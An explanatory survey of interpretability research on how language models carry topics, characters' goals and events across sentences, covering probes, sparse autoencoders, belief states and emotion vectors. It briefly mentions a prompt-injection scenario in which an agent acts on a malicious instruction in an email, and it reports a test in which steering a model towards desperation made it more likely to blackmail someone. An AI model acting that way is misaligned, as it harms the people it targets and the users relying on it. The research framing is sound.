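# How interpretability research tracks topics, characters' goals and events across sentences in language models

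## What it means for a variable to persist across sentences

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what the numbers inside such a network stand for. Many of the facts that help with prediction belong to a single word, such as whether it is a noun or a plural. Others belong to the passage: what it is about, what is happening in it, what one of its characters wants. Facts of this kind can hold for many sentences while every word changes. Even a very short story has several of them:

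> Mara wants to catch the last ferry. She packs a bag. Her brother Tom wants her to stay, so he hides her keys. She searches the kitchen. The radio plays an old song. She hears that the ferry is cancelled and decides to call her aunt.

| Sentence | Topic | Current event | Mara's goal | Tom's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara wants to catch the last ferry. | Mara's journey | getting ready to leave | catch the ferry | not yet known |
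| She packs a bag. | Mara's journey | packing | catch the ferry | not yet known |
| Her brother Tom wants her to stay, so he hides her keys. | Mara's journey | Tom hides the keys | catch the ferry | keep Mara at home |
| She searches the kitchen. | Mara's journey | Mara looks for the keys | catch the ferry | keep Mara at home |
| The radio plays an old song. | Mara's journey | the search, presumably still going on | catch the ferry | keep Mara at home |
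| She hears that the ferry is cancelled and decides to call her aunt. | Mara's journey | news of the cancellation | catch the ferry, then call her aunt | keep Mara at home |

Mara's goal changes only once, abruptly, in the last sentence. Tom's goal does not change. Readers first learn of it in the third sentence, but he may have wanted her to stay all along, so the first two rows are marked "not yet known" rather than "none". The radio sentence gives no evidence about either goal, so only someone who had read the earlier sentences could name them. "She searches the kitchen" is a less extreme case, since it mentions neither the keys nor the ferry but makes sense to anyone who remembers them.

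The columns also change at different rates. The event changes with nearly every sentence, Mara's goal lasts for more than five sentences, and the topic continues after the story ends. A variable's typical duration, counted in tokens, is usually called its timescale.

### Slow change, constancy and relevance

A persistent variable is a property of the text, or of the situation it describes, that keeps its value over many tokens. Discussions of persistence often conflate three properties that can occur separately.

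- **Slow change.** The value moves in small steps from one token to the next. The daylight in a scene that runs from afternoon into night behaves this way, and so does the tone of a letter that begins stiffly and grows warmer.
- **Piecewise constancy.** The value stays the same for a long stretch and then jumps. The token at which it jumps is the change point, and the jump can be of any size.
- **Long-range relevance.** The value at one point in the text helps to predict the text much later. This puts no condition on the tokens in between. The hiding place of Mara's keys could go unmentioned for fifty pages and still decide what happens when she opens the right drawer.

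A goal is usually piecewise constant and relevant over a long range of text, and it rarely changes slowly. Characters can waver between goals, but there is no natural halfway point between, for example, catching a ferry and calling an aunt.

Slow change and piecewise constancy are easy to confuse because simple statistics can be the same for both. For example, a variable might go from 0 to 1 over 61 tokens. If it changes evenly, each of the 60 steps between neighbouring tokens is 1/60. If it stays at 0 and then jumps to 1, 59 steps are 0 and one is 1. The average step is 1/60 in both cases, but the largest step differs.

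The research literature has the same ambiguity, and often uses "slow" to mean "seldom changing". In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that meaning evolves smoothly over a text while grammar fluctuates from word to word. But they formally assume that high-level variables are nearly constant, with almost the same values at any two tokens from the same sequence. Their results also fit constancy. When they joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one sequence, the signals they extracted were fairly steady within each text and switched at the boundaries between texts. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) likewise contrast slow-moving context with fast-moving new information, then use the slow part to find the boundaries between events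 in stories, where one would expect jumps.

The security of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, offers a practical example of long-range relevance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) describes an agent that reads a malicious instruction in an email or web page, reasons for hundreds of tokens, and only then acts. Those tokens need not mention the instruction. The model might keep a signal of the instruction active throughout, or it might retrieve the instruction from its earlier position only when it acts, and long-range relevance is compatible with both.

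### How a transformer carries information between tokens

Nearly all large language models are transformers or contain large parts of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the standard account of how they work. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The original transformer used 512 numbers per token. Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, two small open models used repeatedly in research on persistence, use 768 and 2,304. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks. A model may have from 12 to 96 layers, or more.

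Each layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. With $x_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at token position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + a_t^{(\ell)} + m_t^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $a_t^{(\ell)}$ is the output of an operation called attention, and $m_t^{(\ell)}$ is the output of a small feedforward network that works on one position at a time. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position and one layer is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel through which layers communicate, with one layer writing a vector into it and a later layer reading that vector out. The paper also notes that information stays in the stream until some layer removes it. This information persists from layer to layer at a single token,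 but the stream does not carry it from "ferry" to "kitchen", as the ferry story requires.

Only attention does that. Learned matrices turn the activation at each position into three shorter vectors, a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The model compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and takes a weighted average of the values:

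$$a_t = \Big(\sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s\Big) W^O, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The softmax ensures that the weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ are positive and sum to one, $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and $W^O$ is another learned matrix that maps the result back to the length of the residual stream. For example, the query at the word "searches" might match the key vector at the word "keys" in the previous sentence, and information from the value vector at "keys" would then be added to the residual stream at "searches". A layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and none of them can move information from a later position to an earlier one.

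Because no position can attend to later ones, later text never alters the keys and values of earlier tokens. The model can therefore compute them once and store them in the key-value cache. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* explains that this cache grows with every token. Recurrent networks and their modern relatives, state space models, instead keep one state of fixed size and update it with each new input, so everything they retain about the past has to fit into that state.

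A transformer has no such single memory vector. The residual stream at each position starts from the embedding of that position's token, and attention heads add information from the keys and values of earlier positions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) notes that the model produces the next token from the activation at the last token alone, but the next position does not start from that activation. Mara's goal could therefore be stored in the cached keys and values at "wants" and "ferry", at several layers at once, or the model could rebuild it in the residual stream at each new token, or both. This leaves thousands of places where a researcher might look for the goal.

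Some recent models combine state space layers with attention layers. Goomba Lab reports that language models improve when the two kinds of layer alternate, with between 3 and 10 state space layers for each attention layer. The state space layers pass a fixed-size state from token to token. The studies of persistence by Bhalla and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues used ordinary transformers.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and ablation

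Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two ways of studying a network's internals. A researcher can start with a concept and search the network for something that corresponds to it, or break the network into parts and then try to work out what each part does. Probes belong to the first approach and sparse autoencoders to the second. Steering and ablation experiments can follow either.

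A probe is a simple classifier that reads a labelled variable from activations. To build one for Mara's goal, a researcher would collect many stories, label every token with the character's current goal, record the activations at one layer, and fit a rule such as $\sigma(w \cdot x_t + b)$, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's numbers into a probability. The researcher would then test the rule on stories that weren't used to fit it. If the rule works, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple rule can extract, but the model may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore classes probing as a correlational method, which must be combined with interventions to support causal claims. The rule may also have picked up something other than the goal, since a probe that only detected recent mentions of boats would do well on the first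 five sentences of the ferry story.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, much smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$f(x_t) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x_t + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x_t) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, produces a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero; $\sigma$ is now a function that sets weak entries to zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each strength by its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. A feature is one of these directions together with its strength at every token. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\|x_t - \hat{x}_t\|^2$ and either penalises using many features or caps their number. Luo and colleagues used dictionaries of 16,384 features, with a limit of about 20 active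 features per token, for activations of 768 or 2,304 numbers. To interpret a feature, a person or another language model looks at the passages where it is strongest and writes a label. Bhalla and colleagues quote one from an existing SAE, "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences". The equations contain only one position $t$, so a standard SAE encodes each token separately, which makes it awkward for studying anything that persists across tokens.

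Steering tests how moving a model's activation along a direction affects its output. The researcher replaces $x_t$ with $x_t + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction from a probe or an SAE and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and then lets the model continue. Luo and colleagues asked a model whether an attack had occurred in a transcript, moved its activation along a direction and against it by 10% of the activation's length, and measured how far the balance between "yes" and "no" shifted. The effect is harder to grade in open-ended writing. Bhalla and colleagues scored both whether the intended content appeared and whether the text still made sense, because strong steering along an ordinary SAE feature often makes a model repeat one token. If the output changes as predicted, the model responds to the direction, but it may not rely on that direction without steering.

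Ablation tests whether the model uses a variable by removing it from the activations. For a single direction $u$ of length one, the researcher replaces $x_t$ with $x_t - (u \cdot x_t)\,u$, which leaves the activation with no component along $u$. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives the general form for several directions, $x' = x - \alpha P x$, where $P$ projects onto the space that a probe identified and $\alpha = 1$ removes that component completely. The paper also repeats the procedure with random spaces of equal size. Without this comparison, a drop in performance would be little evidence that the model uses the variable, since deleting any 64 directions may do some damage. A persistent variable can also remain available after ablation at one position. If a researcher deletes Mara's goal from the stream at "kitchen", a later layer can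 still retrieve it from the keys and values cached at "ferry". An ablation at one position that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the variable.

### The text, the model and the method

If a researcher searches a model's activations for a character's goal and finds nothing, the text may not give the character a goal, the model may not represent that goal, or the method may fail to detect it. The researcher needs to check each possibility separately.

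We can determine whether a text has the variable by reading it, without using a model. A timetable, for example, has a topic but no character with a goal. Readers of the ferry story can tell what Tom wants but not why he wants it, so a label for his motive would be the labeller's guess. If careful readers disagree about a label, we can't expect any probe to predict it well.

Whether a model represents the variable depends on its activations, and there is good evidence that these carry over a great deal from earlier text. Lubana and colleagues measured how much of the activation at one token they could reconstruct from the activations at the tokens before it, and found that a context of 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. This figure doesn't identify what carries over, because topic, style and format would all raise it even if the activations held no trace of a goal. Asking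 the model is also unreliable. *Causal Tongue-Tie* reports that models can encode the direction of a cause but fail to express it in their yes-or-no answers, so a model that gave the wrong answer about what Mara wants might still encode the right one.

Whether a method shows the variable depends on how the method works. Bhalla and colleagues observe that standard SAEs often return features for punctuation and particular words. This may be because language models have little deeper structure to find, or because SAEs are poor at finding it. They favour the second explanation, and their experiment supports it, at least for topics. When they changed how the SAE was trained but left the language model alone, they recovered more information about subject matter, so that information must already have been in the activations. Their tests used labels for the subject of a question, the question a token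 came from, and parts of speech, but not for the goals of anyone in the text.

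## Why topics, goals and events outlast the words that reveal them

Mara's wish to catch the ferry lasts for several sentences, but grammar works over much shorter distances. A noun usually follows "the" within a few words, and by the next sentence that "the" hardly matters. Texts have slow variables because writers and their characters keep topics and intentions for much longer than it takes to finish a sentence.

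### Local grammar and lasting content

Griffiths, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Integrating Topics and Syntax* (2004), built a statistical model of text around this difference. It has two parts. A topic model supplies the content words, and a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states in which each state depends only on the last one or few, supplies the grammar. To generate a document $d$, the model first draws a mixture of topics $\theta_d$, which stays the same to the end. For each word it then draws a class $c_i$ that depends on the class before it. One class stands for content, and the word's probability is

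$$P(w_i \mid c_i, \theta_d) = \begin{cases} \sum_z \theta_d(z)\,\phi_z(w_i) & \text{if } c_i \text{ is the content class,} \\ \phi_{c_i}(w_i) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\phi_z$ gives the word probabilities of topic $z$ and $\phi_{c}$ those of class $c$.

Griffiths and colleagues fitted the model, with 200 topics and 20 classes, to about 13 million words of general and educational prose. They gave it no information about grammar or meaning, but it learned to separate the two. For example, one topic contained "blood", "heart", "pressure" and "lungs", and one class contained "in", "for", "to" and "on". A topic model without the grammatical part put "the" and "of" into nearly every topic. The combined model also assigned the text a higher probability than either part did alone.

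Which words reveal a slow variable depends on the collection of texts. When the researchers fitted the model to 1,713 papers from a machine learning conference, "model", "algorithm" and "network" ended up in the grammatical classes, because all the papers used these words in much the same way.

The model does not represent goals or events. Its topic mixture cannot change partway through a document, and it takes no account of the order of the content words, so it could not represent Mara's change of plan in the last sentence. Psychologists of reading have a richer notion, the situation model, associated with Rolf Zwaan and Gabriel Radvansky. This is a reader's mental picture of the circumstances a text describes, including where the characters are and what they want. In event segmentation theory, Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues propose that people revise this picture mainly at the boundaries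 between events. Both accounts describe human readers, and language models may work differently, although Lubana and colleagues recovered event boundaries in stories from a language model's activations.

### Why predicting the next token rewards remembering a goal

Training rewards a language model only for giving a high probability to the token that comes next, so the model will learn to track a goal, such as what Mara wants, only if doing so improves its predictions. A small calculation shows when tracking a goal helps.

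Suppose that Mara has one of two goals, to catch the ferry or to stay at home, and that there is a 0.1 chance of her switching from one to the other with each new sentence. A reader is 95% sure that she wants the ferry. The next sentence begins "The radio plays an old song", which is equally likely under both goals. The reader learns nothing from it, but Mara may have changed her mind in the meantime, so the reader's belief should fall:

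$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86.$$

Now the same sentence continues "while she looks for her keys", an action four times likelier if she wants the ferry. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{4 \times 0.86}{4 \times 0.86 + 1 \times 0.14} \approx 0.96.$$

If the search came in a new sentence, Mara would have had another chance to switch goals, and the belief would be 0.79 before the search and 0.94 after it. Her actual goal stays the same throughout, but an accurate internal record of it would still rise and fall with the amount of recent evidence.

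Without evidence, the belief's distance from 0.5 shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per sentence. Three uninformative sentences take the belief from 0.95 to 0.73, and ten take it to 0.55. If the chance of switching were 0.01, the belief would still be 0.87 after ten. The best rate of forgetting therefore depends on how often the variable changes, and a good predictor would need different rates for topics, goals and events.

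Suppose the search has a probability of 0.4 if Mara wants the ferry and 0.1 if she doesn't. A reader who is 86% sure that she wants the ferry gives the search a probability of 0.358. A reader who has forgotten the earlier sentences, and is only 50% sure, gives it 0.25. The standard training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so if Mara does search, remembering reduces the loss by 0.36 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Averaged over the cases where she searches and those where she doesn't, the saving is only about 0.03 nats. It is zero for the sentence "The radio plays an old song". The saving from remembering a goal is small and often comes much later in the text, but it adds up over the many stories in a training corpus.

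### Belief states in trained transformers

The same calculation works for any number of hidden states. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the belief as a row vector $\eta$ with one probability for each state. After token $x$ it becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and producing $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones that makes the new probabilities sum to one. For Mara, each entry is the chance of switching or staying multiplied by the chance of the observed words under the resulting goal.

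The researchers trained small transformers on sequences from artificial processes of this kind and looked for $\eta$ in the activations. One process had three hidden states and three tokens. Beliefs about three states can be drawn as points in a triangle, and the beliefs that an ideal observer of this process passes through form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64 numbers of the final activation reproduced this fractal. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the activations, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle, so fitting alone did not produce the fractal.

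Their second experiment is more relevant to goals. It used a process with 36 possible belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token and differ only in what they predict later. Similarly, in the radio sentence, Mara's two goals make the word "song" equally likely. The trained transformer represented such states differently, even though predicting the next token did not require it. Distances between its activations closely matched the distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched the distances between next-token predictions much less closely ($R^2 = 0.31$). Recovering the beliefs required activations from all the layers together, because the last layer alone was not enough.

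A story has several hidden variables, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly as variables are added. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a single stream of tokens generated jointly by five hidden processes. Tracking every combination would take $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes $5 \times 2 = 10$. The networks used about ten, with the processes in subspaces at right angles to one another. Separate tracking loses information when the variables remain linked even after the tokens are known, as Tom's goal is linked to Mara's. Even then, the networks first learned to track the variables separately and added dimensions later.

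All of these sequences were artificial, and the main experiments on parallel processes used sequences of only eight tokens. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea generated 400,000 short documents with Gemma-2-2B while a hidden variable steered the model's activations. The variable had eight values, each of which added a different SAE direction. At each token it had a 0.95 chance of keeping its value, so a value lasted about 20 tokens on average. When it changed, it could move only to a neighbouring value on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear readout of the transformer's activations identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The readout also predicted the ideal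 observer's probabilities moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.49.

Much of this success came from recognising the current value by its effect on recent words. A second transformer, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the same documents. The gap between the two transformers disappeared when Jerpelea looked only at tokens before the variable's first change, where knowing which value can follow which doesn't help. The first transformer's advantage therefore seems to come from learning how the variable moves. Jerpelea did no causal experiments, so the results don't establish that the transformer uses the belief when it predicts.

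Finding belief states in a model trained on ordinary text is harder, because nobody knows the true hidden states. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features whose combined strengths could encode probabilities over three or more states. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the combined features predicted upcoming tokens better than the best single feature on at least one of two tests. This was true of none of the three randomly assembled groups. Only one of the five also scored high when Levinson used it to steer the model, and the random groups' steering scores overlapped with those of most real candidates. The apparent states in that group were first-, second- and third-person writing, and the other groups mostly concerned grammar or register. This is preliminary evidence for belief states in a large model, but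 none of them is a belief about a goal.

The best evidence from stories concerns emotion and genre. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (*Stories in Space*, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked it to rate qualities such as how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. They also ran the stories without any question and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activation at the last token. On new stories the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the activations contained this information even when the model wasn't asked for a rating. Steering shifted the ratings over the course of a story, and steering towards sadness also raised anger.

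These ratings describe the story as a whole, so they would not distinguish Mara's fear from Tom's, a limitation that Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model updates mainly at event boundaries, because the researchers asked for a rating after every sentence, regardless of what happened in it.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) directly studied how a model updates after an abrupt change, using numbers instead of stories. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand random numbers with a mean of 300, then switched the mean to 700. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value, but their spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A sudden change in the text can therefore leave a model uncertain long after its predictions have moved to the right answer.

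### How quickly the past fades

We can measure how strongly distant parts of a text depend on each other without knowing what the hidden variables are. How quickly this dependence fades with distance gives evidence about the process that produced the text. In a Markov chain, where the future depends only on the present state, it fades exponentially. In Mara's two-goal process, for example, the correlation between her goals $n$ sentences apart is $0.8^n$.

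Hierarchies behave differently, as Henry Lin and Max Tegmark described in 2017. Suppose that a chapter's theme determines the themes of its sections, these determine the paragraphs, and so on down to single words, with two branches at every level. Two words $\tau$ positions apart typically have a common ancestor about $\log_2 \tau$ levels up, so the path between them through the tree has about $2\log_2 \tau$ steps. If each step multiplies the correlation by $\lambda$, then

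$$\lambda^{2 \log_2 \tau} = \tau^{-2 \log_2 (1/\lambda)},$$

which is a power law. The difference is enormous at long distances. With $\lambda = 0.8$, words 1,024 positions apart are 20 steps apart in the tree and have a correlation of about 0.01. In a chain with the same loss per step, the correlation would be about $10^{-99}$.

Written texts do show long-range correlations, which earlier researchers traced to the nesting of paragraphs and chapters. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, extend this kind of measurement from words to the layers of a language model. They take a layer's activation at each position $t$ and shift and rescale it so that its mean is zero and its average squared length is one. With $y_t$ for the result, and angle brackets for an average over many texts, the autocorrelation of layer $\ell$ at lag $\tau$ is

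$$c_\ell(\tau) = \langle\, y_T \cdot y_{T-\tau} \,\rangle,$$

the average dot product between the activation at a reference position $T$ and the one $\tau$ tokens earlier. If each $y_t$ simply marked which token stood at that position, this would measure how often the same token occurs at both places beyond chance. In deeper layers it measures the same thing for whatever variables the activations encode. A topic present at both positions raises the curve even if the two positions share no words.

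Earlier studies measured related quantities. David Skrill and Samuel Norman-Haignere (2023) altered tokens to measure how much preceding text affects each layer's activations, and found short, exponential windows in early layers and longer, power-law windows in deeper ones. Eghbal Hosseini and Evelina Fedorenko (2023) measured how sharply the path of activations bends from one token to the next, and reported that language models learn to straighten it. Cagnetta and Acevedo regard this curvature as related to their own measure but limited to neighbouring tokens.

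### A language with known hidden variables

To find out what raises the curve, Cagnetta and Acevedo first used an artificial language, the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sentence starts as one symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with a pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. Each level has 32 possible symbols, and each symbol can be replaced by any of eight pairs. No pair can come from two different symbols, so a complete sentence determines the whole tree of symbols behind it. They trained a five-layer transformer on this language until its predictions were nearly optimal, then used regression to work out which of the 63 symbols in the tree, hidden or visible, each activation encoded.

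In the first layer, every second position mainly encoded the hidden parent of the pair that had just ended. Deeper layers encoded symbols higher in the tree and kept them for longer. In layer 3, the symbol covering tokens 17 to 24 accounted for 90% of the activation's variance at token 24, where the network could first identify it. It still accounted for 79% one token later, but only 2.6% by token 31.

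This persistence explains why the autocorrelation curve looks like a staircase. That same symbol is available from token 31 back to token 24, seven tokens earlier. In layer 4, the curve falls by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8, and by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4, where the symbol one level lower stops contributing. Cagnetta and Acevedo report that persistent codes account for 55–95% of the measured curve. In their more detailed breakdown, the three symbols their theory singles out contribute less on their own, giving 32–52% at lags 1 to 3 and 74–83% at lags 4 to 7 in layer 4. The total reaches the reported range only when one also counts other symbols that the network encodes at both positions.

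Before training, the curve was flat because nearly uniform attention mixed the same earlier tokens into every position. Training removed this flat component and then built the staircase step by step, starting at the shortest lags. The step at lags 1 to 3 was in place when the network had learned three levels of the tree, and the step at lags 4 to 7 appeared when it had learned four. Judging by the loss, each step came one stage after the network had learned the corresponding symbol, so the network may start to carry a symbol forward only when it begins to learn the next level up. These results come from one grammar and one training run.

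### Persistence in pretrained language models

The true hidden variables in real text are unknown, so Cagnetta and Acevedo used SAE features as stand-ins. They defined a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active. They measured it in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, on encyclopedia articles and on The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. In all five models, persistence rose with depth, then levelled off or dipped slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Autocorrelation also rose. Across a model's layers, the correlation between median persistence and summed autocorrelation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

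However, the features did not last long. In Gemma 2 2B, the average persistence among the 1,000 most active features of a layer rose from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8. In every model, fewer than 1% of these features in any layer lasted more than 25 tokens on average, even when the researchers ignored gaps of a single token, whereas Mara's goal lasts for more than forty. Most of the features they measured therefore lasted about as long as a phrase. But SAEs may understate persistence, since a weakly active feature can drop out for one token and then return.

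A feature that is active very often will have long runs by chance and will also raise the autocorrelation. To test whether this explained the results, the researchers shuffled the token positions within each sequence, which destroys the order but leaves each feature's frequency unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, average persistence after shuffling stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every depth, so frequency explains little of the original rise in persistence. The autocorrelation curve became flat but did not drop to zero, and its height still grew with depth. The remaining autocorrelation comes from the sequence's average activation, which all its tokens share.

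Cagnetta and Acevedo then subtracted that average from every activation. The flat part disappeared, and the summed autocorrelation rose through the first half of the network and roughly levelled off in the second. This agrees with a result from the Jacobian lens, a method for reading concepts from activations, which showed that concepts persisted most in the middle layers. The subtraction also made autocorrelation follow persistence more closely in most models, though not in Gemma 2 9B.

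Subtracting the average can remove the variables that last longest. If a 200-token passage is about ferries throughout, that topic is part of the average. The uncorrected curve includes the topic along with everything else the tokens share, such as style and format. The corrected curve keeps only what varies within the passage, which would include a goal that changes halfway through.

In the last experiment, the researchers examined 500 long stretches in which a persistent feature stayed active. For each stretch, they deleted that feature's direction from the activations at every token except the last, then recalculated the average autocorrelation with the last token. As a control, they deleted a feature that was active at the start of the stretch but did not persist.

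| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.9 / 3.2 | 7.5 / 5.8 | 58.8 / 68.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.2 / 3.0 | 6.2 / 4.6 | 53.0 / 53.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2 / 13.3 | 18.0 / 24.3 | 43.7 / 60.4 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.4 / 4.2 | 5.6 / 4.4 | 68.1 / 64.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 / 7.3 | 20.3 / 10.3 | 65.8 / 67.6 | 0.2 / 0.1 |

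*Reduction in autocorrelation, in percent, on The Pile / on encyclopedia articles.*

One persistent feature out of thousands accounts for 3–13% of the autocorrelation, and the control for less than 1%. Part of this difference arises because deleting the control removes less of the activation. In Gemma 2 9B, where the researchers checked, the persistent feature typically made up 1.2% of the activation's squared length and the control 0.29%. The experiment changes only the recorded activations and doesn't run the model again, so it identifies which features make up the autocorrelation but doesn't test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

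Another limit of the dot product, which Cagnetta and Acevedo acknowledge, is that it registers a variable only if the model encodes it along the same direction at both positions. If a model encoded Mara's goal in one direction at "ferry" and in an unrelated one at "kitchen", the goal would add nothing to the curve. The same would be true if the model stored the goal at "ferry" and left it out of later activations until it was needed for a prediction.

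## Signals active at every token and information recalled when needed

A model could store Mara's goal only at the token "ferry" and still use it five sentences later, because attention can reach any earlier position. It would not need to represent the goal at "radio" or "song". Researchers searching activations for a goal therefore need to know whether models keep such information active at every token or retrieve it when needed.

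### Continuous encoding and recall from context

Let $z_t$ be the value of a persistent variable at token $t$, such as Mara's current goal. A model encodes the variable continuously if, at some layer $\ell$, a single readout $g$ satisfies

$$g\big(x_t^{(\ell)}\big) \approx z_t$$

at every token from the one that reveals the value to the next change point, whether or not the value helps to predict what comes next. A model recalls the variable from context if it stores the value at certain earlier positions and fetches it only at later tokens where the prediction depends on it. The readout then fails at the tokens in between.

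Signals active at every token and information recalled when needed both rely on attention, because the residual stream starts afresh at each token. They differ in whether the model retrieves or rebuilds a character's goal at every token or only at those where it matters.

The radio sentence can distinguish continuous encoding from recall because Mara's goal does not help to predict "old" or "song". If the model encodes the goal continuously, a probe trained on other stories should still find the ferry goal at those words. If it recalls the goal only when needed, the probe should fail there and succeed again at "She" in the next sentence, when Mara next acts. A mix is also possible. A model might write a summary of each sentence at its full stop, or a chatbot might gather relevant information at the start of its turn.

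| | "old" in the radio sentence | Full stop after "song" | "She" in the next sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous encoding | readable | readable | readable |
| Recall from context | not readable | possibly readable | readable |
| Storage at punctuation | not readable | readable | readable |

Even if the model recalls Mara's goal only when needed, the goal might be active at the full stop, because the model predicts the start of the next sentence there and that sentence may well be about Mara. Words in the middle of the sentence make a better test. The signal's strength matters too, since a goal could be faintly active at every token and become strongly active only when Mara acts. A weaker signal at "old" is not enough to reject continuous encoding, because an accurate belief about her goal should weaken a little over an uninformative sentence.

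Models probably recall some information only when they need it. *Transactional Attention* (2026) describes an agent that receives a credential early in a conversation and needs it 4,000 tokens later to write code. The credential's tokens get almost no attention for most of that time, so the model is very unlikely to be copying them forward at every step. Methods that save memory by dropping rarely attended tokens from the key-value cache delete the credential before the agent needs it. Mara's goal may not be recalled only when needed, because it affects the meaning of much of what she does, while the credential is an arbitrary string with no use until the agent writes the code.

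### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most direct evidence about lasting states of characters concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write short stories in which a character experiences one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion. They then recorded the model's activations on these stories and averaged them from the 50th token onwards. If $\bar{x}_e$ is the average for emotion $e$, the vector for that emotion is

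$$v_e = \bar{x}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{x}_{e'}.$$

Finally, they removed from each vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral text. The component of a token's activation along $v_e$ then measures how strongly the emotion is present at that token. Most of the results come from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The vectors influence what the model does. For example, steering an early version of the model towards "desperate" made it more likely to blackmail someone in a test scenario. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found similar vectors in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with the same arrangement from negative to positive emotions. That replication covered how the vectors relate to each other, not when they are active.

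In Sonnet 4.5, the vectors were strongest where a story expresses an emotion or lets a reader infer one. To see what happens elsewhere, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote two versions of a message in which a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately. The rest of the message describes an anniversary party with friends and live music and is identical, so any difference in the activations at the party words must come from the earlier text.

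Early layers showed almost no difference there. In late layers, the "happy" vector stayed more active in the "good" version. The difference was largest at "throwing", remained small through the description of the party, and became pronounced again at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. This looks like a mixed case, with a weak signal throughout and a strong one just before the model responds. It is also a less demanding test than the radio sentence, because the state of a marriage changes the meaning of an anniversary party.

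The model seems to prepare its reply at the colon. In eight other prompts, the emotion vectors at the colon correlated strongly with their average over the first 20 tokens of the reply ($r = 0.87$), compared with 0.59 for the punctuation mark at the end of the user's message. The model could compute both the vectors at the colon and the tone of the reply from the same earlier text, so these figures do not establish that the tone comes from the colon.

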